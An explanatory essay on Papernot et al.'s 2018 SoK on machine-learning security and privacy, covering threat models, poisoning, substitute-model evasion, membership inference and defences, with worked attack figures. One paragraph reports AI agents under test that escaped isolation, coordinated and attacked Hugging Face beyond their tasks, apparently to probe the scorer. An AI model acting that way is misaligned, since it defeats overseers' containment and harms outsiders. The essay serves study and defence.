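# "SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning" by Papernot, McDaniel, Sinha and Wellman (2018)

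## What the paper is and the ideas it starts from

*SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* surveys attacks on machine-learning systems and defences against them. Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel of Pennsylvania State University wrote it with Arunesh Sinha and Michael Wellman of the University of Michigan. They posted a first version in November 2016 as *SoK: Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, and the final version appeared at the third IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy (EuroS&P) in London in April 2018. The paper proposes a single threat model for machine learning, which describes what an adversary wants, knows and can do, and uses it to classify the known attacks and defences.

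SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of computer security paper that organises existing results. According to *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*, a website that lists such papers, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has published them since 2010, following discussions at a 2008 workshop on the science of security. Researchers worried that their field kept forgetting its past work and produced too many small results that added little to general understanding, according to the symposium's *Systematization of Knowledge Frequently Asked Questions*. In EuroS&P's 2018 *Call For Papers*, the organisers excluded surveys without new insight and listed a "convincing, comprehensive new taxonomy" as one contribution that would qualify. *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* reports no experiment of its own, so its value depends on whether its way of organising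 existing work helps people think.

Papernot and colleagues wanted to address the fragmentation of research on the security of machine learning. The machine-learning, security, statistics and theory-of-computation communities were all working on the subject, but they had no common vocabulary. The paper includes examples of this, such as an adversary's own imitation of the target model, which different writers call a "substitute", "surrogate" or "auxiliary" model. A footnote addresses the term "sensitivity", which privacy researchers use for the change in a model's output when one training record changes, and which people who study manipulated inputs use for something else.

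### Models, training and the shared distribution

In the paper's notation, a machine-learning model is a function h that takes an input x and depends on a set of numbers θ, its parameters. The input is a list of features, such as the pixel values of a photograph. In a malware detector, x describes a program file and h(x) is usually a pair of probabilities, one for "malicious" and one for "benign". Training is the search for good values of θ. In supervised learning, where every training input comes with the right answer, the algorithm adjusts θ to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from those answers. The developers then check the model on test data kept out of training. Afterward, during inference, θ stays fixed and the model computes h(x) for new inputs.

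The paper distinguishes training from inference throughout, because an adversary's access to each phase limits what they can do. An adversary who can reach the training data can change the parameters θ, while one who arrives after deployment can only choose the input x and perhaps observe the output h(x). The distinction is less clear in online learning, where the system keeps updating θ as new data come in, so an attacker can gradually change the model with inputs sent at runtime. Papernot and colleagues note that attackers had already done this to spam filters and network-intrusion detectors.

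Papernot and colleagues explain most clearly in the preprint why a model that scores well on test data can be expected to do well in deployment. They use the theory of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which assumes that every data point, an input x with its right answer y, comes from one fixed but unknown probability distribution D. The goal is to find the function with the lowest expected loss under D, but only a sample is available, so the learner minimises the average loss on that sample. Given enough data, and an algorithm that comes close to that minimum, the theory guarantees that with probability at least 1 − δ the learned function's expected loss is within ε of the best that any function in the learner's chosen class could achieve.

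The guarantee depends on the training data, the test data and the inputs in actual use all coming from the same D. An adversary need not respect that assumption, and the authors wrote in 2016 that most attacks amount to changing D during training or at inference. For example, a spammer can add cheerful words to a message so that a trained filter lets it through, which shifts the distribution at inference. He can also plant the same keyword in many of the spam emails that the filter will train on, and later send spam without it. This second attack is an example of poisoning, the corruption of training data so that the trained model misbehaves.

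Even when no data is poisoned, the guarantee has another gap because it covers only *expected* loss. A model can score close to 100 per cent on the test and still be badly wrong in regions where data points from D are rare, because few test points fall there. An attacker can deliberately search for inputs in those regions.

### Four security properties

Security textbooks commonly sort harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability, the "CIA triad". Papernot and colleagues apply each term to machine learning. Confidentiality means that the model's structure and parameters, or its data, stay hidden from anyone not entitled to them. Integrity means that an adversary cannot choose the model's outputs. It is lost, for example, when a driverless car misreads a doctored traffic sign and accelerates. Availability means that legitimate users can get useful outputs when they need them, which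 is no longer true if an attacker can bring the car to a halt at will.

The paper adds privacy to the triad, which protects the people whose data trained the model. Privacy differs from confidentiality in who distrusts whom. The owner of a valuable trading model who distrusts its customers wants the parameters kept confidential. Patients whose records trained a diagnostic model may distrust the model's other users and want privacy.

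Papernot and his colleagues acknowledge that the borders between these categories are not sharp. Attackers often use the same methods against integrity and availability, and availability has no clear meaning for a model considered apart from the system around it. Their table of known attacks at inference also lists theft of a model's parameters under "Privacy", although by their own definitions it is a breach of confidentiality.

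### The earlier schemes

Much of this had a history. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, had already built a taxonomy at Berkeley around the example of a network-intrusion detector. They described an attack by three properties:

- *Influence*: a causative attack alters the training process through the training data, and an exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes the learner for information.
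- *Specificity*: a targeted attack concerns one data point or a few, and an indiscriminate attack would be satisfied with any error of the right general kind.
- *Security violation*: an integrity attack gets an intrusion classified as normal, and an availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable.

They also named the assumption about D, calling it stationarity, and pointed out that online learning weakens it.

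Five years later, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), which shares several authors with the earlier paper, kept the three properties and added privacy as a further kind of violation. It also described security as a game in which the defender picks a learning algorithm and the attacker picks ways to corrupt the training and evaluation data. One of its examples is the "dictionary attack" on the spam filter SpamBayes, in which the attacker sends emails stuffed with ordinary words. Once the filter has trained on them as spam, it starts to block legitimate mail, and the exasperated user may switch it off. The attack is therefore causative, indiscriminate and directed at availability. It worked even when the attacker controlled only a small share of the training set.

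Papernot and colleagues took privacy, which the field had already considered, and listed it as a separate property alongside confidentiality. They also counted the model itself among the things worth protecting. Their definition of integrity is wider too. The Berkeley definition treats a violation of integrity as an intrusion that passes as normal, which fits little besides a detector. "Outputs of the adversary's choosing" also applies to a face recogniser or a game-playing agent.

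The word "targeted" has different meanings in this literature. Barreno and colleagues use it for an attack on particular data points. In later work on manipulated images, it usually means that the attacker has chosen the wrong answer the model should give. The 2018 paper calls this "source-target misclassification".

Papernot and colleagues claim three advances over earlier work. They consider the entire data pipeline, from the camera or network sensor through the model to the action that follows, whereas others had considered only the learning algorithm. That is fair to say of the 2006 paper, in which Barreno and colleagues expressly left aside how raw network events become data that a learner can use. The survey also covers adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often slightly, so that the model gets them wrong. Researchers coined that term after the Berkeley taxonomies appeared.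 Finally, it covers recent progress towards practical learning with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change an algorithm's output. Huang and colleagues had already discussed privacy-preserving learning, but no one had yet made it practical for large neural networks.

In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, from the University of Washington and Microsoft Research, credited the 2018 paper with the first systematic account of security and privacy in deep learning. They placed the Berkeley work before the deep-learning era.

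### The preprint and the published paper

The two versions share most of their text, and people cite them almost interchangeably, but their differences affect what each can be cited for.

The preprint is the more theoretical of the two. It has the section on PAC learning described above, and Papernot and colleagues return to that theory when they discuss defence. There they set up a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. The defender publishes a classifier, and the adversary then picks the best way to alter the data, with a penalty for every change to an input. Finding the best classifier to publish means solving one optimisation problem inside another, which is NP-hard in general, so no known efficient method handles every case. The preprint also has a full section, "No Free Lunch in Adversarial Learning", on the trade-off between a model's accuracy and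 its resistance to manipulation when data are limited, with proofs in an appendix.

The published paper omits the PAC section, the game and the theorem. It adds a section on trust models, which assign a level of trust to each party involved in a deployed system. It credits Huang and colleagues among the sources of its threat model, while the preprint credited only the 2006 taxonomy and an earlier paper by Papernot, McDaniel and others. It also updates the survey with attacks and defences from 2017.

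The endings also differ. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues ended with the tension they had formally derived between security or privacy and the precision of a model's predictions. They ended in 2018 with sensitivity, meaning how much a model changes with its training data and how much its output changes with its input. In the published text, they do not explain the changes.

The 2018 paper retains traces of the preprint's theory. Its abstract still calls for an understanding of sensitivity "à la PAC theory", and its section on poisoning still refers to altering "the distribution D", but only the preprint explains why a shared distribution matters. Newcomers would do well to read that explanation first. Readers need to cite the preprint for the theorem and the published paper for the discussion of trust.

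### What the authors left out

Papernot and colleagues mostly discuss classification, the assignment of inputs to categories, "for brevity and ease of exposition". This focus also reflects the research available to survey, nearly all of which concerned supervised learning. They discuss reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, when they have results to report. They suggest that poisoning attacks on classifiers may carry over to reinforcement learning because many such agents contain supervised components. This is more conjecture than finding, though they cite one demonstration of an agent that learned the wrong policy under attack.

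Papernot and colleagues do not cover the effects of AI on the safety of societies, and refer the reader to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 review by Dario Amodei and colleagues. They write that a driverless car needs a secure vision model to be safe, but that such a model cannot guarantee that the road stays open to other vehicles. They leave that wider question to future work. In the preprint, an attack that forces a driverless car to stop brings highway traffic to a standstill, but in the published paper it only deprives the owner of the use of the car.

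The paper also has some narrower exclusions. It cites representative works rather than trying to cite everything, skips trusted computing platforms for machine learning, and covers fairness only where it touches security or privacy, since a proper survey of fairness would need its own SoK. It leaves out the theft of data or models during training, which it treats as the same access control problem that any server has. That choice fits a little awkwardly with the promise to cover the whole pipeline, because an intruder who copies patient records off the training server harms the patients as much as one who extracts them from the finished model.

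## How to write a threat model and place an attack in it

Papernot and colleagues build a threat model in four steps: map the places where an adversary could interfere, decide how far to trust each party, rank the adversary's capabilities, and name the adversary's goal. In an invented example, a company obtains 10,000 patient records from three hospitals and trains a model that uses blood results and a chest scan to estimate how likely a patient is to have each of several lung diseases. Clinics pay for each query to the model, which stays on the company's servers and returns a list of probabilities.

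### The pipeline

At inference, data pass through four stages. Sensors or databases supply the raw input, software turns it into features, the model computes an output, and a person or machine acts on that output. In the diagnostic service, a scanner records the patient's body in a file, the model computes probabilities from it, and the doctor uses them to make a decision. Every point where an adversary can interfere with this process is part of the attack surface. Someone could swap the labels on two blood samples, edit the scan file at the clinic, break into the company's server, or alter the probabilities before they reach the doctor.

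The training data have their own pipeline. Doctors made the diagnoses, clerks turned them into codes, and the company cleaned the result. An adversary could interfere at any of these steps.

The map should include every model in the system. When Evtimov and colleagues examined deployed products with millions of users, they often traced vulnerabilities to the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, later models had to process data outside the range they could handle. The diagnostic company might use a small model to check that an upload is a chest scan, and a failure in that check would affect everything downstream.

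### The actors

The paper sorts the people around a system into four classes:

- *Data owners* own the data or environment in which the system operates, or hold it in trust. Here they are the hospitals.
- *System providers* build the system, as the company does.
- *Consumers* use the service. These are the clinics.
- *Outsiders* have incidental access or can influence the inputs, like a patient in the scanner.

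Each actor is trusted, untrusted or partially trusted. A partially trusted actor is trusted to do certain things or to refrain from them. For example, the company may trust a clinic to pay its bills but not to refrain from copying the model. Papernot and colleagues recommend no particular trust model and think it is probably impossible to identify even a set of good ones, so whoever writes the threat model has to decide how far to trust each actor.

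The patients whose records trained the model are hard to place on the list because they neither build the system nor use it, and the hospitals hold their data for them. This protects patients only while they and the hospital want the same thing. If a hospital passes on records against its patients' wishes, the patients have reason to regard it as an adversary, so a careful user of the list would enter patients and hospitals separately.

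### What the adversary can do

During training, the weakest capability is reading some or all of the data, which an adversary can use to train an imitation of the model and test attacks on it. The next step up is injection, which means adding records, while modification means changing existing ones. The strongest capability is logic corruption, which means tampering with the learning algorithm itself, as a dishonest software contractor might be able to do.

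An adversary's capabilities at inference range from black-box to white-box. A clinic with an account is a black-box adversary that can use the model as an oracle, sending inputs and observing outputs. A white-box adversary knows the model's architecture, its parameters or both. Companies sometimes reveal this information unintentionally. For example, Papernot and colleagues point out that developers compress models to run on smartphones, where someone may reverse engineer the parameters. If the diagnostic company built its model into a scanner, every buyer could try to recover the parameters in the same way.

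The labels "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse to use alone, and the paper applies them inconsistently. Its definition counts knowledge of the training data as white-box, but its table of attacks at inference lists several attacks that need such data as black-box. It is safer to state what the adversary sees and how often. A clinic that sees the probability of every disease learns more per query than one that sees only the most likely disease, and either clinic learns more from 10,000 queries than from ten.

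### What the adversary wants

The adversary's goal is to breach integrity, availability, confidentiality or privacy. An integrity goal needs more detail, because an adversary who wants a particular wrong diagnosis has a harder task than one who will accept any error. Lowering the model's confidence may also be enough. If the clinic's software alerts a doctor only when the probability of disease exceeds 80 per cent, pushing a true case down to 75 per cent suppresses the alert, even though the model still ranks the right disease first.

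Whether a leak breaches confidentiality or privacy depends on the trust model. Suppose a clinic uploads a patient's scan as a query to a company's model. If the clinic does not trust the company, and a company employee looks through the stored scans, the breach is one of confidentiality. If the company later trains on that scan, and a second clinic works out from the model's answers that it was in the training data, the breach is one of privacy, because one user has learned about another user's patient. If the second clinic instead uses the answers to reconstruct the model's parameters, the breach is again one of confidentiality, and the company is the victim. The second clinic uses the same query service in both cases, so the route of a leak does not determine which property is breached.

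A finished threat model can be short. In one example, the adversary is a clinic with a paid account. The company trusts the clinic to pay but not to send genuine scans. The clinic sees all the probabilities the model outputs, can make 5,000 queries a month and knows nothing else about the model. It wants the model to classify a healthy patient's scan as diseased so that the clinic can bill for treatment. A hospital clerk who can edit training records needs a separate threat model.

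The table places three well-studied attacks in the scheme.

| Attack | Phase | What the adversary needs | Property at stake | Adversary in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training | Power to add or change records | Integrity, or availability if the aim is a useless model | Hospital clerk |
| Evasion through a substitute model | Inference, black-box | Queries and the model's top answer | Integrity | Fraudulent clinic |
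| Membership inference | Inference, black-box | Queries, the model's probabilities and the record in question | Privacy | Insurer with an account |

### Poisoning

How much of the data would the clerk have to control? Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learning algorithm that requests training examples one at a time. With probability 1 − β it receives a genuine example. With probability β it receives whatever an adversary chooses, and this adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the right answers, the distribution of the data and the algorithm's internal state. In a large dataset, β is roughly the share of the data under the adversary's control. In the form that Papernot and colleagues quote, the result is that no algorithm can guarantee an error rate of ε unless

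β ≤ ε/(1 + ε).

For an error rate of 10 per cent, the limit is 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1 per cent, which the survey rounds to "less than 10%". In the example, that is about 909 of the 10,000 records.

The formula follows from a counting argument. Suppose that a share ε of all patients have the same profile, and that the algorithm can learn only from the training records whether this profile means disease. Genuine records with the profile make up (1 − β)ε of the data. If the clerk adds an equal number with the opposite diagnosis, the evidence is evenly split and the algorithm can do no better than guess. A wrong guess misdiagnoses every patient with the profile, so the error rate is ε. The clerk therefore needs β = (1 − β)ε, which rearranges to β = ε/(1 + ε).

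By this reasoning, an attacker needs few tampered records to target a small group. If the profile covers 1 per cent of patients, about 99 are enough, and the damage would barely show in the model's overall accuracy.

The bound limits what an algorithm can guarantee against the worst possible adversary, so a given model may survive 10 per cent tampering or fail at 8 per cent. Papernot and colleagues describe an experiment by Battista Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines, a common type of classifier. An attacker who flipped labels at random had to change about 40 per cent of them to do damage. Flipping the labels of examples that the model classified with confidence lowered that figure by about 10 percentage points.

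Part of the gap comes from the difference between random and deliberate errors. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) explains that developers can adapt many efficient algorithms to reach arbitrarily high accuracy when labels flip at random, as long as the flip rate is clearly below one half. When an adversary picks the errors, the noise rate essentially sets a minimum error for any algorithm. A company that tests its model only against random mistakes in the records will overestimate how well the model resists the clerk's deliberate errors.

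### Evasion through a substitute model

The fraudulent clinic cannot access the training data or the model's parameters, but it can exploit transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one model to fool another. The clinic queries the target model and uses the outputs to train a substitute. It then looks for adversarial examples that fool the substitute, whose parameters it knows, and submits them to the target.

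Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, tried this on MetaMind, a company that trained models automatically for its customers. They uploaded 50,000 images of handwritten digits, and MetaMind trained a model on them that was about 95 per cent accurate. Starting from 150 other images and seeing only the labels that the model returned, they trained a substitute that was 81 per cent accurate. MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24 per cent of the images they altered using the substitute. When they started instead from 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad, the substitute's accuracy fell to 67 per cent, but MetaMind's model still misclassified 78.72 per cent of the altered images.

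In a follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) made 800 queries to a model hosted by Amazon and got it to misclassify 96.19 per cent of their altered images. A Google-hosted model misclassified 88.94 per cent. Amazon's documentation later showed that its model used logistic regression, a simple technique that the researchers had also used for their substitute. Transfer was much less reliable elsewhere. Depending on which model the adversarial examples came from, a decision tree misclassified between 47.20 and 89.29 per cent of them, and a deep neural network between 0.82 and 38.27 per cent.

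The survey offers two explanations for transfer. Each model makes errors across a space of many dimensions, so the error regions of two models are likely to overlap. Two models that perform the same task about equally well probably also draw similar boundaries between the classes.

These experiments show that hiding a model's parameters does not protect its integrity, but they are weaker evidence of how often a real clinic would succeed. The researchers attacked digit recognisers that the services had trained for the researchers' own accounts, and they counted any wrong digit as a success. The clinic needs the model to classify a healthy patient as diseased. If the model could answer only "healthy" or "diseased", any error on a healthy patient's scan would do, but a clinic that wants to bill for one particular disease must cause a specific error, which is harder. According to Papernot and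 colleagues, attackers are more likely to reach a chosen wrong class with examples that fool several different substitutes at once.

### Membership inference

The insurer already has a patient's record and wants to know whether the company trained its model on it. If all the training records came from people with lung cancer, learning that the patient's record was among them would reveal the patient's diagnosis.

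Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, exploited the fact that models often respond differently to records they were trained on. The attacker first trains several "shadow models" on similar data to imitate the target. Since the attacker chose that data, they know which records each shadow model was trained on. They use the shadow models' outputs for records inside and outside the training sets to train a separate attack model, which learns to tell the two apart. Finally, the attacker applies the attack model to the target's output for the patient's record. The survey describes the shadow models as if they inferred membership themselves, but the attack model does that.

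In one test, which is close to the invented example, Shokri and colleagues gave Google's service 10,000 records of hospital stays in Texas to train a model that predicts each patient's main procedure. Their attack used ten shadow models. For half of the 100 procedures, more than 70 per cent of the records that the attack identified as training records had been in the training data, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For more than 20 procedures, the figure exceeded 85 per cent. On retail purchase records, the median was 94 per cent against a Google model and 74 per cent against an Amazon model in its default configuration.

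These percentages come from tests with equal numbers of members and non-members, which made guessing as hard as possible, but an insurer would not usually face an even split. In the retail test against Google, the attack caught nearly every member, so a figure of 94 per cent means it wrongly flagged about six in every hundred non-members. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, the insurer would flag about seven people to find that one. The attack is therefore more useful for checking a patient whom the insurer already has reason to suspect is a member than for searching a whole customer list.

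Other evidence suggests that the risk is higher than the 2016 figures indicate. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) reports that models trained on small groups of hospital patients often memorise a lot, and a 2022 re-examination found that the standard shadow-model attack substantially underestimates leakage.

### Common mistakes

An availability goal should name the service, the people who need it and how soon they need it. Users of the scheme often make the mistake of defining availability for the model alone. A ten-minute delay matters more to a patient in an emergency room than to one who has come for a yearly check. An adversary can also cut off the blood results and leave the model running on incomplete input.

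Another mistake is to treat a secure model as a secure system. Even if the diagnostic model computes the correct probabilities, the clinic's software can attach them to the wrong patient. Papernot and colleagues also call a secure model "necessary" for a secure environment, which seems too strong. Evtimov and colleagues note that engineers commonly build secure systems with some insecure components. A doctor who checks every diagnosis, for example, can catch errors that the model cannot.

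A more serious problem is choosing an unrealistic adversary. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed papers on defences against small changes to inputs. Nearly all of the papers assumed an attacker who receives a random input and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. A pirate streaming a boxing match can crop the picture, because viewers will tolerate it. An attacker can also submit unaltered inputs and wait for the model to make a mistake. Ian Goodfellow worked on both this critique and the two substitute-model papers. Evtimov and colleagues reached the same view from their work on deployed systems.

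For example, the fraudulent clinic does not need a substitute model if it can upload a sick patient's scan under a healthy patient's name.

The survey's pipeline partly addresses this. An adversary who cannot edit the features directly has to change something in the physical world, and the change must still work after the camera and the software behind it have processed the input. Papernot and colleagues concluded from experiments with printed images and patterned glasses frames that such attacks often need larger changes, and that physical constraints may leave the adversary fewer errors to exploit. Anyone who maps the pipeline first is therefore less likely to assume that the adversary makes tiny edits to pixels. But the four steps don't prompt the user to look for an easier attack. Gilmer and colleagues help here by asking whether the adversary chooses the starting input, what the altered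 input must preserve, and whether a person will look at it.

The list of actors also has a gap, as an incident from July 2026 shows. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their reasoning showed they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, thought their main motive was to understand how the test's automated scorer worked.

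OpenAI fits the list as the system provider and Hugging Face as an outsider, but the agents that carried out the attack belong to none of the four classes. The list covers people who might attack or misuse a model but omits the model itself as a source of harm. This inference comes from comparing the list with the incident, and neither METR nor Papernot and colleagues draw it.

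## How to judge a defence by the paper's findings

The "take-aways" on defences in Papernot and colleagues' survey give a buyer or reviewer three things to check: whether the defence removes the model's errors or only hides them, whether it withstands an attack that its designers did not train the model on, and whether any privacy guarantee is formal.

### Hidden gradients

An attacker with white-box access usually follows the model's gradient. For each pixel of a scan, they calculate how much the output would change if that pixel became slightly brighter, and these slopes show which pixels to alter and in which direction. A defender can make this harder by training the model so that the slopes around its training examples are close to zero, which Papernot and colleagues call gradient masking. This defence is weak because a model with a flat slope at one point can still give a wrong answer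 a little further away.

Their main example is defensive distillation, a defence that Papernot and McDaniel had themselves proposed with others. A classifier computes a raw score for each class, and a final step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Distillation changes how the network learns those scores:

1. The defender trains a first network, dividing its scores by a number T (the "temperature") before softmax. A high T evens out the probabilities.
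2. The first network labels the training images with probabilities, such as an 80 per cent chance that a digit is a 7.
3. The defender trains a second network on those labels, again dividing by T.
4. When the second network goes into use, the defender sets T back to 1.

The second network is trained with its scores divided by T, so it learns to produce scores about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Setting T to 100 raised the average combined size of a network's scores from 5.8 to 482.

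Suppose a network scores "diseased" 5 points above "healthy". Softmax turns that gap into a probability of 99.3 per cent, which a small change to the scan still alters measurably. Multiplying every score by 100 widens the gap to 500 points, and the probability is then so close to 1 that a computer working at ordinary precision calculates a slope of zero. But the highest score is still the highest, so any altered scan that fooled the network before would still fool it.

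In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation resisted a second attack in addition to the one they had first tested. That same month, Carlini and Wagner made small changes to the original attack, chiefly dividing the scores by T again before computing the slopes. Distillation had cut the original attack's success rate to 0.45 per cent, but the modified version made a distilled network classify 96.4 per cent of digits as a wrong digit of the attacker's choice, altering 4.7 per cent of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86 per cent of the time on an undefended network, though Carlini and Wagner note that they had tuned it for distilled ones. In a follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they presented three new attacks that always succeeded, with or without distillation.

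An attacker can also avoid the flat slopes by computing gradients on a substitute model. Papernot and colleagues had already evaded distillation this way, and they conclude that the method defeats any defence that hides gradients without correcting the model's errors. That conclusion is broader than their evidence supports. In the body of the survey they write only that the attack is "likely to apply", and in their own tests fewer than 1 per cent of the examples in some sets of adversarial examples transferred to a deep network.

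Later work supports the conclusion with a different attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Taxonomy and Terminology of Attacks and Mitigations* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US standards agency NIST, describes an attack that replaces the hidden gradient with an approximation. This attack broke several defences without a substitute model.

A simple check for gradient masking is to compare direct white-box attacks with black-box attacks through a substitute model. A white-box attacker knows everything that a black-box attacker knows, so the direct attacks should succeed at least as often. If they succeed less often, the defence is probably hiding gradients. Carlini and Wagner advise finding out why an attack fails and looking for an argument that nobody can adapt it to succeed.

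### Attacks the model has not seen

Adversarial training is meant to correct the errors themselves. The defender generates adversarial examples during training and trains the model to give the right answer for each. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced the computation this takes with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the model's loss. On MNIST they shifted each pixel by 0.25 on a scale from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink), which leaves the digits readable to a person. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered digits. After training that gave equal weight to clean and altered digits, the error rate on altered digits was 17.9 per cent. Training on random noise of the same size instead left it at 86.2 or 90.4 per cent, depending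 on the kind of noise.

These figures are now historical. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same attack for training and testing, and when the trained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4 per cent. Their results also show a possible sign of masking. Adversarial examples made on the original network fooled the trained one 19.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than examples made on the trained network itself. The gap is small and might mean little, but masking would produce a gap in this direction.

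*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) gives a reason to take that hint seriously. A single-step attack, such as the fast gradient sign method, only approximates the worst possible change to an input. A network trained against such an attack can therefore lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by distorting its gradients so that the single step produces a harmless image. In experiments, single-step attacks on adversarially trained networks produced images that even undefended networks classified easily.

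In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) fine-tuned networks on images from the fast gradient sign method, then tested them with a different attack, their own DeepFool. They found that the fine-tuning had made the networks less robust, and attributed this to the fast gradient sign method changing images more than necessary.

In the 2016 preprint of their survey, Papernot and colleagues called it essential to train on examples from all known attacks. By the 2018 version, they thought that no training set could cover every possible input, and that future defences would need models that are uncertain about inputs far from their training data.

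Using a model's uncertainty to detect adversarial examples has run into difficulties. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that detecting these examples is as hard as classifying them correctly. They add that the examples may come from the same distribution as the training data, in which case nothing unusual about them would make the model uncertain.

Defences against poisoning have a similar problem. According to the survey, most assume that poisoned records look unusual, but a hospital clerk can enter a wrong diagnosis for an ordinary patient. The NIST report calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cites an impossibility result for defences against attacks on a subgroup.

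### Defences that have held up

By March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues counted three classes of defence against evasion that had proved resilient:

- *Adversarial training* has survived in a stronger form, which generates its examples by repeated steps. It is expensive, and it usually lowers accuracy on clean data.
- *Randomised smoothing* adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the most common answer. It comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter that answer, but typically only for some of the test inputs.
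- *Formal verification* uses mathematical tools to prove that a given network is robust. It is costly, scales poorly and supports only some of the operations that networks use.

All three defences give up some accuracy for robustness, and according to the NIST report, designing a model that is both accurate and hard to evade is an open problem. Many other defences failed once researchers designed attacks specifically for them, and one team broke 13 of them.

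The proofs also cover only the types of changes they were written for. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing webpage detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing gradients. A guarantee against small changes to pixels might not have stopped them.

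### Formal privacy

A company could test its diagnostic model against the known membership inference attacks and find that they fail, but that would leave the attacks nobody has invented yet. Differential privacy covers those too. Let A be a training algorithm that includes some randomness, and let T and T′ be two training sets that differ in one record. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

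Pr[A(T) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(T′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here ε is the privacy budget, not the error rate in the poisoning bound. A smaller budget means stronger privacy. δ is a small allowance for failure.

Suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, and that without a patient's record there is a 10 per cent chance that training produces a model whose answers lead an insurer to refuse her cover. Adding her record can raise that chance to at most 11.05 per cent, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. With ε = 5 the multiplier is about 148, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

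The same arithmetic limits membership inference. If δ is negligible and the insurer starts out 50 per cent sure that she is in the training data, no attack can make it more than 52.5 per cent sure when ε is 0.1, or 73 per cent when ε is 1. Shokri and colleagues' attacks reached 94 per cent on one unprotected model.

δ needs as much attention as ε. An algorithm that picks one of 10,000 patients at random and publishes the whole record satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000. A safe δ therefore has to be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

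The guarantee also does not cover everything that patients might regard as private. Papernot and colleagues discuss an attack that recovered genetic information about patients from a model that predicts medicine doses. The attacker already knew each patient's stable dose, and Papernot and colleagues could not tell whether the leak came from the model or from the correlation between doses and genes. Differential privacy limits what a patient's own record adds, so it does not hide a correlation that the model would have learned without that record.

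Differential privacy requires noise, which the developer can add to the data, the training process or the model's predictions. The noise makes estimates less precise, as in randomised response, a data-collection method that the survey describes. Suppose that each patient answers a yes-or-no question truthfully half the time and otherwise picks an answer at random. A patient whose true answer is "yes" then says "yes" 75 per cent of the time, and one whose true answer is "no" does so 25 per cent of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and ε is its natural logarithm, about 1.1. To estimate the share of true "yes" answers as precisely as it could from truthful answers, the company needs at least four times as many patients.

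Papernot and colleagues attributed the loss of accuracy in differentially private neural networks both to the noise itself and to a gap in the mathematics. Nobody could tightly bound how much one training record changes the trained network, so developers had to add enough noise for the worst case, "often at the expense of utility". Noise added to predictions has to grow with the number of queries the model answers. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still warned that differentially private models may be less accurate.

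### Two kinds of sensitivity

The published survey closes by arguing that privacy depends on how sensitive a learning algorithm is to its training data, and security on how sensitive the trained model is to its inputs. Papernot and colleagues also call for research on the sensitivity of the gap between a model's performance on training data and on test data, which they regard as central to both privacy and security.

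In extreme cases, a model can be sensitive to its inputs but not to its training data, or the reverse. A hand-written rule that diagnoses disease whenever one particular pixel is brighter than 0.5 uses no training data, so it reveals nothing about patients, but a tiny change to that pixel can flip the diagnosis. A model that ignores the scan and always outputs the diagnosis of the first patient in the training file is unaffected by altered scans, but it reveals that patient's diagnosis to anyone who queries it.

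Still, a defence aimed at one property can help with another. Differential privacy limits the influence of each training record, so it also limits what a poisoner can do with one, as noted in the NIST report. The protection weakens quickly as the number of tampered records grows. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, one tampered record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1.105, and ten can multiply it by at most 2.7. For the 99 records that were enough to mislead a model about 1 per cent of patients, the limit is a factor of about 20,000, which is no protection.

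Distillation made the model less sensitive to infinitesimal changes in its input but left it just as sensitive to changes of the size that attackers make. Security depends on how far the output can move across all the changes an adversary can make, so the thesis needs careful wording.

### The preprint's theorem

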